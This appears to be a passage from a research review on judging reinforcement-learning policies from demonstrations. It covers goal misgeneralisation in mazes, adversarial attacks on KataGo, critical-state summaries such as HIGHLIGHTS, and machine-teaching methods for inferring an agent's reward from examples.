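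This is encouraging, but still a long way from a method a robot buyer could use. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent from a single random seed, so they couldn't directly measure how much chance contributes. They also needed hundreds of agents to fit the model. Even the finding about shapes may not carry over. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained on yellow lines had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, following colour instead of shape.

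### How much variety is enough?

The simplest remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to vary the training so that pursuing the wrong goal no longer earns a high reward. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues had similar success with a small grid on which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step games almost always had monsters around, so shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. An agent trained on 100-step games met enough monster-free situations to behave almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games.

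A little variety in training isn't always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then widened the area where the cheese could appear. The agent did better as the area grew, but it still used location as a guide until the area was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the wrong goal leads to worse behaviour in a share α of the training levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Training never finds exactly the best policy, so suppose it accepts any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. It may then accept this agent's policy if α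 is no larger than ε. For example, if one level in 1,000 is an exception and ε is 0.01, ordinary training cannot reliably rule out the wrong goal.

An alternative is to train for the smallest possible *worst-case regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best policy in the level where that gap is largest. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret everywhere. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero therefore falls at most ε short of the best policy in any level, however rare. The guarantee covers only levels that the training program can generate, and only if the reward is correct in them.

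In practice, the program keeps a stock of levels in which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score, and trains it on those. An agent that always heads for the corner falls short when the cheese is elsewhere, so such levels accumulate in the stock. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on randomly drawn levels in three kinds of maze:

- **Cheese usually in one corner.** Ordinary training needed exceptions in about 10% of levels before the agent reliably went for the cheese. All the regret-based methods managed with 1%.
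- **Cheese usually on a dish.** Ordinary training already worked with exceptions in 1% of levels, and regret-based methods worked with fewer.
- **Keys and chests.** Only opening chests earned a reward, but keys were scarce in most training levels, so an agent could do well by collecting every key it found. Ordinary training again needed about 10%, and one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training.

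The trouble in the last maze came from using the agent's highest score so far in a level as the estimate of the best possible score. With few chests, the agent rarely got a high score by luck, so the estimate was too low and hid how badly the agent was doing. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues supplied the exact best scores, their strongest method worked in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception. Exact best scores are easy to compute for a small maze but generally not for a car or a robot arm.

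When the training levels contained no exceptions, even the strongest method failed unless it could create them by editing existing levels. So someone still has to build a training program that can produce the right kind of exception, though they don't have to know which exceptions will matter.

Misgeneralisation also varied in degree within a single maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls and starting square fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. With better training, the agent found the cheese in more positions, but some agents found it in only part of the maze. One demonstration with the cheese out of its corner therefore doesn't show that the agent will find it everywhere. Telling viewers how widely the cheese moved during training would probably help them more.

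### Go programs and general-purpose robots

Go programs have had far more varied training than any of these agents, because they improve by playing enormous numbers of games against themselves. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The opponent, which didn't play Go well, won by steering KataGo into unusual positions where it made serious blunders. Human experts could learn the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

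In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built examples of the troublesome positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood freshly trained attackers. A collection of KataGo's ordinary games would accurately show a viewer how it plays against normal opponents but would not reveal this weakness. Such a weakness may rarely matter for a machine that nobody is trying to defeat.

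Robots can end up in unfamiliar states without an opponent. General-purpose robot policies take in camera images and a written instruction and return movements of the arm. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these policies in simulation. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes, with changes to the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting position among the most damaging. Changing the wording of the instruction had little effect, and further tests suggested that the policies tended to ignore the instruction altogether. As with the coin, a successful demonstration can't reveal this if the scene alone is enough to determine the task. The demonstrator would have to keep the scene the same and ask the robot to do something else.

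## Does it help to show the states where the choice matters most?

In many states, it hardly matters which action a policy chooses. A car on an empty highway can speed up a little or drift slightly to one side and still arrive at the same time. But a car in traffic has to slow down at once if the one in front brakes hard. Huang and colleagues argue that a viewer therefore needs to know only what a policy does in *critical states*, where the choice of action matters much more than usual.

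The argument is about a person who supervises the machine and can take control. She can leave the machine alone when she thinks little depends on its next action, even if she doesn't know what it will do. She can also leave it alone in a critical situation if she has seen that the policy treats the situation as critical and acts correctly. She should take over when she considers a situation critical and the policy doesn't treat it as critical.

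Viewers have less to predict if they only need to know what the policy does in the states where the choice matters most. That could be enough to prevent crashes, but not for someone who needs to know a delivery robot's exact path.

Small choices can also add up. If the delivery robot loses 1 point for each needless turn, no single turn looks critical, but a policy that makes 20 of them loses the whole reward for a delivery.

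### Measuring how much a choice matters

Huang and colleagues' first rule counts a state as critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold. *Entropy* measures how random the choice of action is. With action probabilities p, it equals −Σ p ln p, which is zero if the policy always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The rule works only if the policy acts randomly when little is at stake. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that is almost deterministic everywhere, which would make every state look critical, so they used a training method that gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly. Even then, a policy could collect the bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator, so they found action values more reliable.

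Their second rule subtracts the average action value from the highest. The difference estimates how much the agent would lose by picking its next action at random. For the steering policy, they divided the continuous range of actions into 200 options and averaged over them.

HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm by Amir and Amir, scores a state by subtracting the worst action value from the best. Septon and colleagues used the same rule for a driving agent, but for Ms. Pac-Man they subtracted the second-best value. Their version of the game accepts nine actions, including diagonal moves that it converts into straight ones. Agents often ignore these redundant actions and give them low values, so the gap between the best and worst values is a poor measure of how much the choice matters.

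These rules can give completely different results. Suppose the loaded delivery robot can face three situations, each with four possible moves. Beside an open stairwell, one move would send it down the stairs and the other three are equally good. At a junction, two moves lead towards the destination and two lead into deep mud. In front of a lift whose doors are about to close, going in is much better than any other move. Suppose also that the probability of each move is proportional to e raised to its action value.

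| State | Action values | Entropy | Best − average | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairwell | 10, 10, 10, −2 | 1.10 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Junction | 10, 9, 0, 0 | 0.58 | 5.25 | 10 | 1 |
| Lift | 10, 5, 5, 5 | 0.12 | 3.75 | 5 | 5 |

If there is time to show only one state, ranking by low entropy would select the lift, best minus average the junction, and best minus worst the stairwell. Entropy and best minus worst rank the three states in opposite orders.

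The choice affects what a viewer can learn. A robot that moved at random would avoid the stairs three times out of four, so seeing the robot avoid them is weak evidence of competence. Seeing it enter the lift is better evidence, because a random robot would do so only one time in four. Amir and Amir acknowledge that their rule has a related weakness, which is that when many actions are available, the worst may be one that no agent would ever consider.

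Researchers haven't agreed on what makes a state critical. Saulières lists eight works that summarise policies by critical states and notes that their definitions differ.

### Turning the scores into clips

HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary while the agent plays simulated games:

1. At every step, it calculates the importance of the current state.
2. If the summary isn't full, or the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, it adds the state and drops the least important one if necessary.
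3. It saves the steps just before and after the chosen state as a clip, so that viewers can see the context.
4. It waits a set number of steps before considering another state, so that clips don't overlap.

In their experiments, Amir and Amir ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 steps each.

The most important moments of a game are often similar, so five narrow escapes from the same ghost could take up most of a summary. To reduce this repetition, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. A less important state can keep its place if it is different enough from the others. Huang and colleagues reduced repetition another way. They recorded 10,000 steps, took the most critical 10%, grouped these into ten clusters of similar states, and showed the most critical state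 from each cluster.

HIGHLIGHTS is still used as a baseline, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025), a study of text summaries.

### Pong and the simulated highway

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to mistakes in a set of critical states. They used Pong, in which each player moves a paddle to return a ball. They made up five sets of critical states rather than taking them from a trained policy, and each set had at most one kind of mistake. Some of the 72 participants saw a correct set. Others saw a set with a wrong action, a harmless state presented as critical, or one kind of critical state missing. A comparison group read only that the policy won 95% of its games. Everyone then said whether they would take control in six situations, two of which participants had generally agreed were critical.

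When people saw the policy take a wrong action, their trust in it, their willingness to use it and their belief that it could manage without help were all clearly lower. Leaving out critical states had no significant effect on these ratings. People who saw sets with missing critical states or with harmless states tended to take control more often, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). With only about 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Almost half of those who had seen the policy handle similar situations correctly still chose to take over in a critical one.

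In the second study, Huang and colleagues trained two networks to steer a car on a simulated highway, one for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The networks had similar crash rates, at one per 700 steps and one per 640, but the one with less training failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other could handle. They divided the 60 participants into three groups, which saw ten critical states, random states or one minute of ordinary driving from each network. Participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

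People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse network than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction reliably. Trust ratings differed in the same direction, but not significantly.

This is good evidence that critical states can help people tell two networks apart when their crash rates are nearly the same, but weaker evidence that people will take over at the right moments. Across the seven critical situations, people who had seen critical states were less likely than the other groups to take control from either network, even though the worse network couldn't handle two of those situations. The clips may therefore have made people appropriately less worried about the better network but also less ready to correct the worse one.

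### Choosing between Pac-Man agents

Amir and Amir tested whether people could choose the better of two agents. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which then averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and earned a bonus each time they picked the better one.

In the first experiment, 40 people saw summaries made by HIGHLIGHTS, clips from random moments, and the first clips of the agent's play. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips. If people got 60% right with random clips, for example, they would get about 78% right with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games.

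HIGHLIGHTS had a much larger advantage over the first clips, with odds 12 times as high. The first clips were especially misleading for the pair with the largest difference in skill. Amir and Amir think this was because the best agent took more risks early in the game, which made it look reckless. Watching an agent from the start until time runs out can evidently be worse than watching random moments.

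In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips in all three comparisons. When people compared the two weakest agents, the more varied summaries from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2 over plain HIGHLIGHTS. They made no significant difference for the other pairs.

In the first experiment's comparison of the 400-game and 2,000-game agents, HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did, but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

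These agents were also much simpler than a neural network. Each one calculated its action values as a weighted sum of seven features of the game, so eight numbers specified how it valued any action. The experiments show that important moments can reveal differences in skill, but they are little evidence about high-capacity policies, which can behave much less regularly.

### Adding a breakdown of the expected reward

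Septon and colleagues did use neural networks, and asked people what each agent preferred instead of which agent was better. They combined HIGHLIGHTS with *reward decomposition*, which splits the estimated value of each action into parts, one for each kind of reward. For a driving agent, one part might be the expected reward from going fast and another the expected reward from changing lanes. The network estimates each part separately, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total. A bar chart can then show which kind of reward contributed most to a choice.

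In each of two environments, people saw either important or randomly sampled states, shown either as videos or as still images with bars. The random sampling favoured states that occurred often. After screening, 127 people judged four agents that drove on a highway, and 159 judged three that played Ms. Pac-Man. For each pair of rewards, they said which one the agent preferred or that it had no preference.

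The bars improved people's answers in both environments. HIGHLIGHTS videos were significantly better than videos of randomly sampled states only in Ms. Pac-Man. When people had the bars, showing important states instead of random ones made no significant overall difference in either environment.

Septon and colleagues suggest that the highway allowed too little variety in behaviour for the choice of states to matter. The selection rule may also have been unsuitable. A crash ended the episode and all future rewards, so the gap in expected reward between the best and worst actions was probably largest just before possible collisions. All four agents had reason to avoid collisions, so clips of these moments would reveal little about whether an agent preferred speed or changing lanes.

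Important states did seem to help when an agent valued two things similarly. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and people were right about it 55% of the time with important states and bars, 44% with ordinary states and bars, 26% with videos of important states, and 18% with videos of ordinary states. For the Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, HIGHLIGHTS videos raised the share of correct answers from 12% to 30%. But there were three possible answers, so 30% is no better than guessing.

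To use the bars, someone has to divide the reward into meaningful parts before training, which isn't always possible. The bars correctly show the estimates that led to a choice, but those estimates may be wrong about what will happen next.

### When the network misjudges what matters

The rules based on action values rely on estimates from the network that the viewer is trying to judge. If a driving network hasn't learned that pedestrians matter, it may assign almost the same value to braking and continuing when someone steps into the road. The rules would then leave out the state that the viewer most needs to see.

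The CoinRun agent shows how this could happen. The coin had no discernible effect on the agent's estimates of future reward, so a rule based on those estimates would be unlikely to pick out the moment when the agent ran past a coin. Amir and Amir recognise that weak agents may miss states that people consider important, and they propose combining the estimates of several agents. This would help when the agents make different mistakes, but not when they all learn the same mistake from the same training, as the CoinRun agents did.

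Huang and colleagues partly answer this objection. They want the viewer to see which situations the network treats as critical, precisely because it may be wrong. In their example, a self-driving car treats three situations as critical: a red light, a pedestrian on a crosswalk and an empty crosswalk. The empty crosswalk is an obvious mistake, and a passenger might refuse to ride because of it. Another might accept the car but notice that no example shows a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and be ready to take over in that situation.

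It is much harder to notice that the pedestrian is missing than to notice the empty crosswalk. Even in Pong, a simple game where participants generally knew which situations were critical, leaving out a critical state had no significant effect on their trust. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the viewer must know the task well and guess correctly which other states the network considers critical. They suggest showing more states to correct wrong guesses.

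Huang and colleagues chose ten highway examples from about 1,000 highly critical steps. Even an attentive viewer couldn't have known why a state was missing from them. The network might not have rated it as critical, another state in the same cluster might have scored higher, or it might never have come up in the recorded driving. The supervisor should take over in the first case but not necessarily in the others.

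The last possibility is especially likely for rare events. A situation that arises on average once in 100,000 steps has about a 10% chance of appearing in 10,000 steps. The recorded runs also start from the usual positions, so they may never reach the unfamiliar states in which networks behave most surprisingly. Changing the starting positions can help, and researchers have compared critical states with deliberately exploratory ones using changed starting positions.

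Huang and colleagues suspect that a policy whose critical states make no sense will probably fail somewhere outside its training, even if it performs very well in training. This seems plausible, but they leave it for future work. The reverse inference would be more dangerous, because sensible critical states from ordinary runs don't show that a policy will act sensibly in unfamiliar situations.

### Important moments may be unsurprising or unrepresentative

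Viewers may also learn nothing new from a critical state. Everyone expects a car to brake when the car ahead does, so a clip of it braking mainly confirms that expectation. A paper on policy summaries in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) objects that selection by entropy or by gaps in action value ignores what viewers already believe, and proposes choosing demonstrations with a Bayesian model of those beliefs. This approach could include an unusual route through a quiet part of the floor even if the route lowers the robot's score by only one point.

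Important moments can also give a distorted picture of ordinary behaviour. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in an earlier survey also called *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these rules favour extreme moments, when the agent could choose an action much worse than its best one. They consider this useful when the stakes are high. But the clips don't show how the agent gets from one such moment to the next, and in a complex environment the moments may be too far apart for a viewer to connect.

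Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tried a wider range of moments. They define several *interestingness elements*, which they calculate from an agent's record of training and testing:

- **Frequent and infrequent situations** are states that the agent visited unusually often or rarely.
- **Certain and uncertain situations** are states in which the agent almost always took the same action, or spread its choices over many. The first kind resembles Huang and colleagues' low-entropy states.
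- **Maxima and minima** are states that the agent values at least as highly as, or no more highly than, every state it has seen follow them.
- **Sequences** are likely paths from a minimum to a maximum, such as from a busy road to safety.

Sequeira and Gervasio tested these elements on Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and then a river by jumping on logs. One agent played well. Another could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious on the road. A third received such a large penalty for falling in the river that it never learned to cross it. They made 11 kinds of summary, and each participant saw six of them. They told participants that the players were different in every set of videos, and asked how far each player could get and how much help it needed. After excluding people who had rushed or failed a quiz, they analysed answers from 77 participants.

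The table shows how far people's relative ratings of the three agents were from the agents' actual relative performance. A distance of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 is the greatest possible mismatch.

| Clips shown | How far agents get | How much help they need |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
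| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half minima, half maxima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip of each of six kinds | 0.52 | 0.24 |

The study tested only three agents in one game, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the pattern is informative. Seeing frequent situations gave people an accurate idea of how far the agents could get but a poor idea of how much help the agents needed. Infrequent situations did the reverse. People who saw both kinds judged both questions well. People who saw only minima tended to think all three agents had similar problems, and they underestimated the good agent.

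More variety didn't always help. People who saw the summary with one clip of each of six kinds made poor judgements and were the least confident. Sequeira and Gervasio think the mixture confused people and so many clips of rare or uncertain situations made the agents look worse than they were. A single sequence worked surprisingly well, perhaps because it showed the agent dealing with a difficulty from beginning to end.

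None of the 11 summaries used the gaps in action value that define critical states, so the study doesn't directly test HIGHLIGHTS. But it suggests that critical clips would be easier to interpret alongside some ordinary ones. Amir and Amir also recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so they don't give one dramatic event too much weight.

### Ranking whole runs

*Know your Trajectory* (Clifford F, Jay and colleagues, 2025) selects whole runs instead of separate moments. It scores each state in a run by multiplying the gap between the best and worst action values by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal. This measure is the state's estimated value divided by that of the final state, ignoring any minus sign. A run's importance is the average score of its states.

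To explain the agent's choices, they then take the run with the best outcome from the top-ranked runs. At each step in turn, they force the agent to take a different action, then let it continue with its usual policy. If every alternative turns out worse, the comparison gives a viewer a reason for the original choices.

In LunarLander, a simulation of a spacecraft landing, the five top-ranked runs earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. When the researchers ranked runs by the gap alone, the top five earned 117 and lasted all 1,000 steps allowed. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm up to a target height, the averages were close, at 68.8 steps against 70.0.

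Clifford F and colleagues report no test with people. They judged the rankings by the reward and length of the selected runs, which doesn't show that viewers would learn more from those runs. This gap is common in the field; Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed.

The method also aims to find the best runs, which anyone who has recorded the rewards could do by sorting them. The experiments used runs from all stages of training, which show many successive policies, not just the final one. A selection of the best runs would therefore give too favorable a picture of how any one policy behaves. Clifford F and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking offers less insight when all the runs come from a fully trained agent, because most are then about equally good. For such agents, they suggest looking for a few critical states within a single run.

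## If the viewer infers the goal, how few demonstrations are enough?

Rules for finding critical states pick out moments when a lot is at stake. Another approach is to choose demonstrations that reveal the machine's goal. A viewer who knows that the delivery robot avoids both mud and extra steps, and roughly how it weighs one against the other, can predict its route across a floor that wasn't in the demonstrations.

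The viewer first works out the reward function from the robot's behaviour. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from rewards to behaviour. The viewer then plans by comparing possible routes and picking the one that scores best. Engineers mostly use inverse reinforcement learning to let machines learn from people, but Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, chose a car's demonstrations so that a person could infer its reward function.

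The attraction is that a reward function can be much shorter than the policy it produces. Researchers usually write it as a weighted sum,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_kφ_k

where each *feature* φ measures something relevant, such as whether the robot has just entered mud, and each weight w is the number of points it earns or costs. The delivery robot has 200 states on its floor of 100 squares, but three weights, for steps, mud and deliveries, describe its reward on a floor of any size.

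### Working out the price of mud

Suppose the viewer knows that the robot always takes the cheapest route and that only steps and mud cost anything. They don't know the price of mud, c, measured in steps. Two demonstrations tell them a lot:

- One muddy square lies on the direct route, and a dry route is 2 steps longer. The robot takes the dry route, so c is at least 2.
- On another floor, the dry route is 4 steps longer. The robot crosses the muddy square, so c is at most 4.

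A detour on a grid always adds an even number of steps. The two demonstrations therefore settle every choice between crossing one muddy square and going around it, except for exact ties, on any floor. They leave some larger choices open:

| Muddy squares on the direct route | Cost of crossing | Robot goes around if the detour adds | Unknown if it adds | Robot crosses if it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
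| 1 | 2 to 4 steps | 2 | – | 4 or more |
| 2 | 4 to 8 steps | 2 or 4 | 6 | 8 or more |
| 3 | 6 to 12 steps | 2, 4 or 6 | 8 or 10 | 12 or more |

Suppose the robot treats each muddy square as equivalent to c extra steps, and the viewer knows only that c is between 2.5 and 3.5. The viewer can't tell whether the robot will cross two muddy squares or take a detour of 6 extra steps, because it would cross the mud if c were 2.5 and take the detour if c were 3.5. With ten muddy squares, the viewer can't predict the robot's choice for nine detour lengths, from 26 to 34 extra steps.

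The robot's actual penalty for crossing a muddy square, c, is equivalent to 3 extra steps, so crossing two muddy squares is equivalent to taking 6 extra steps. A viewer who saw it do each of these once, on the same floor, could conclude that c is exactly 3 and predict every remaining choice except ties. Even on floors without such a tie, each well-chosen demonstration can halve the range of possible values for c, so ten would narrow it about a thousandfold. By comparison, a viewer who assumed only that the steering policy was smooth needed 625 examples, even though each state had only two numbers.

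The same reasoning can be drawn on a plane. Let w_m be the points for entering a muddy square and w_s the points for taking a step. The robot's detour added two steps and avoided one muddy square, so 2w_s − w_m ≥ 0. Its crossing entered one muddy square and saved four steps, so w_m − 4w_s ≥ 0. Each pair of weights is a point on the plane, and each inequality excludes everything on one side of a line through the origin. The points that satisfy both inequalities form a wedge 12.5 degrees wide, about 3.5% of the full circle.

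With more weights, the space has more dimensions, and each cut removes half of it, leaving a *half-space*. The general inequality is w · (μ_shown − μ_alternative) ≥ 0, where μ lists the expected total of each feature along a route. Bounding k weights on every side takes at least k cuts, but one demonstration can supply several. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends mainly on the number of features and how fine the trade-offs are, rather than on the number of states.

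### Finding the smallest set

*Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2018) turns this into an algorithm. It defines the *behavioural equivalence class* of a policy as the set of all weights for which that policy is optimal. A set of demonstrations also has a class, made up of all the weights for which those demonstrations are optimal. This class is usually larger, because the demonstrations impose fewer constraints than the whole policy. Teaching is complete when the two classes are the same. The viewer may still have the wrong weights, but any weights left in the class lead to a policy that earns just as much of the robot's real reward, unless they make every state equally good.

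Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching or SCOT, needs the robot's reward and its optimal policy:

1. It works out every half-space that the whole policy implies.
2. It removes the redundant ones, such as "mud costs at least 1" when another says "at least 2".
3. It runs the policy from every possible starting state and notes which half-spaces each run reveals.
4. It picks the run that reveals the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeats this until none are left.

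How much a viewer learns from a demonstration can depend heavily on where it starts. In one of Brown and Niekum's examples, a grid of six squares, one run leaves open whether grey squares carry a higher penalty than white ones. From a run that starts in the top right corner, the viewer can learn as much about the goal as from the full policy.

On 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features, SCOT chose about 17 single state–action pairs per grid. A program that inferred the weights from these pairs picked a wrong action in 0.7% of states. An earlier method, which tried to shrink the volume of possible weights, stopped after about eight pairs and left 19% of actions wrong. It took almost three hours per grid, compared with one second for SCOT. Lage and colleagues' model viewer, which copied actions from similar states on a grid of the same size, was still improving after 48 examples.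 The grids and policies were different, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much a viewer can gain from assuming a goal.

SCOT's success is specific to the environment it was given. Two different penalties for mud can produce the same policy on one floor and different policies on another, so the teacher has to decide on which floors the viewer should be able to predict the policy's behavior.

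A viewer can learn even more by assuming that the teacher has chosen the examples well. If black squares were the robot's highest-valued targets, a good teacher would have shown it heading for one, so the absence of such a run is evidence that they aren't. Brown and Niekum built a learner that uses this assumption, and in a simulated ball-sorting task it learned from fewer demonstrations than a standard one. The assumption could mislead viewers if someone chose the clips for an advertisement.

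### Perfect examples for imperfect viewers

SCOT's viewer is a program that draws every inference the demonstrations support. Huang and colleagues tested how far people differ from such a program. They could choose from 21,216 highway situations, each with their simulated car and one other car. The simulated car had five weighted features, including its distance from the other car, its acceleration and how much it turned.

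Huang and colleagues found that a single example was enough for a perfect reasoner. In the chosen situation, every other set of weights they considered would have produced a slightly different path, so a viewer who saw the exact path could rule them all out. People can't see such small differences, so the researchers also tried five models of less exact viewers. In one of these, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if its best path is clearly far from the path on screen, which led to a longer series of examples.

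A study with 161 people compared all six models. After watching the examples, each person saw six new traffic situations and picked which of four paths the car would take. Each answer was scored by the person's confidence, from 1 to 7, counted as negative if the answer was wrong. People who saw the examples from the "clearly far" model scored higher than those who saw the single perfect example (p = 0.025). However, this model was the best of five, so the comparison overstates its advantage, and most of the others did little better than the perfect example. The number of examples had almost no correlation with scores (r = 0.03).

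Even the best model had no significant advantage over eight examples from random situations (p = 0.23). One reason was that people overgeneralised. Those who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to expect it always to merge in front. They did worse on the manoeuvre they hadn't seen than people who had seen no merging at all. When Huang and colleagues added examples so that every manoeuvre appeared, the best model narrowly beat random examples (p = 0.049), but they hadn't corrected for multiple comparisons.

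*Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) tested SCOT more directly, with 162 people. Participants learned three small grid games, one about deliveries and mud. The games used plain shapes in place of the real objects. Participants watched demonstrations, then tried to produce the best path on new grids.

The half-spaces gave a good measure of how hard a test was. The narrower the range of weights for which a path is best, the more precisely the viewer needs to know the weights to predict it. People found a best path in 89% of the easy tests, 68% of the medium ones and 36% of the hard ones.

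The same measure poorly predicted how well demonstrations taught people. In the first of two studies, 54 people saw two or three demonstrations per game. Those who saw SCOT's maximally informative examples got 61% of tests right, compared with 65% for moderately informative examples and 67% for the least informative. These differences weren't significant, and with 18 people per group the study could have missed a modest benefit. But people also tended to rate demonstrations that scored higher on the measure as less informative, so those examples may have been too dense to follow.

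The other 108 people saw five demonstrations per game. Ordering the examples from easy to hard made no difference overall, and on the hard tests people who saw that order did worse than those who saw only highly informative examples (34% against 46% correct). Layout mattered more, with people getting 45% of the hard tests right when successive grids looked alike and had no irrelevant clutter, compared with 31% when the grids were cluttered and dissimilar. If only one patch of mud has changed since the last demonstration, a viewer can see what made the robot change its route.

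In *Making AI Policies Transparent to Humans through Demonstrations* (Lee, 2024), no group averaged more than 50% on the hard tests, even though the five demonstrations contained everything a perfect reasoner would need. Lee concludes that a teacher should balance how much an example reveals against how hard it is to understand.

### Starting from what the viewer believes

How much a demonstration teaches also depends on what the viewer expected. SCOT considers alternatives in which the robot takes one different action and then returns to its best policy. On a muddy floor, the robot in such an alternative may avoid one patch and then walk through the next, which hardly anyone would expect. A person who has just seen the robot avoid mud is more likely to imagine it avoiding mud everywhere.

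*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) describes a method that chooses demonstrations based on what the viewer might currently believe. It samples possible beliefs about the robot's reward weights and works out the route each would lead the viewer to expect. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of those beliefs. For example, after seeing the robot take 2 extra steps to avoid mud, a viewer may think that crossing mud is as bad as taking 3, 6 or 10 extra steps. A viewer who believes 6 or 10 would also expect the robot to take 4 extra steps to avoid it, so seeing the robot walk straight through the mud instead rules out both values.

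In the user study, people taught this way did better on difficult tests but worse on easy ones. In later work, the researchers suggest this happened because people did worse on the ideas taught early. They say the lessons may have moved on too quickly, without checking that people had understood.

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added those checks. A lesson might cover the lowest and highest possible penalty for crossing mud. After the demonstrations, the viewer predicts the robot's path on a new floor. If the prediction is wrong, they see the correct path next to their own, then another demonstration aimed at the mistake, then another test. This continues until they get one right.

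The program tracks the viewer's beliefs with a *particle filter*, a set of possible weights, each with a probability. After a demonstration, weights that fit it keep their probability, and the others lose more the further they are from fitting. The program doesn't rule any out completely, so if the viewer later gives a wrong answer, it can restore a belief that an earlier demonstration should have eliminated. In a user study, this teaching loop reduced the regret of people's answers by 43% compared with a baseline. That is a substantial improvement, although people may have made less serious mistakes rather than fewer. Narayan, who built on this loop, still saw in the earlier work an apparent limit to how well people learn a policy's finer details, whatever the teaching method.

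A more recent proposal is the Bayesian method mentioned in connection with critical states, by Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein (2025). It also starts from a probability distribution over the rewards that the viewer thinks possible. It scores each action the robot could show by

P(action | real reward) ÷ average P(action | reward the viewer believes in)

where an action is more probable the higher its value. The score is high when the robot is likely to do something that the viewer considers unlikely.

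For example, suppose the viewer thinks a muddy square is equally likely to carry a penalty of 3 or 6, the true penalty is 3, and each extra step adds 1. The robot chooses each route with probability proportional to e raised to minus its total penalty. If it can cross one muddy square or take 4 extra steps, it crosses with probability 0.73. The viewer would expect a crossing with probability 0.73 if the penalty were 3 and 0.12 if it were 6, which averages to 0.43. The crossing therefore scores 0.73/0.43, or 1.7. If the detour takes only 2 extra steps, the robot goes around with probability 0.73, but the viewer's average estimate is 0.86, so the detour scores 0.85. The method therefore ranks the crossing as the better demonstration.

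The method then plans a whole sequence of such actions. Unlike Huang and colleagues' method, it doesn't need a fixed list of candidate rewards that includes the real one. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein report that simulated viewers inferred the reward more accurately from its demonstrations than from ordinary expert ones. They have not yet tested it on people or compared it with other teaching methods, so its practical value is unknown.

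### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Demonstrations alone cannot identify a reward function, however many there are. Doubling every weight in the function doesn't change the robot's behaviour. If every weight is zero, all routes are equally good, so any behaviour fits. Teaching algorithms avoid both problems by fixing the overall size of the weights.

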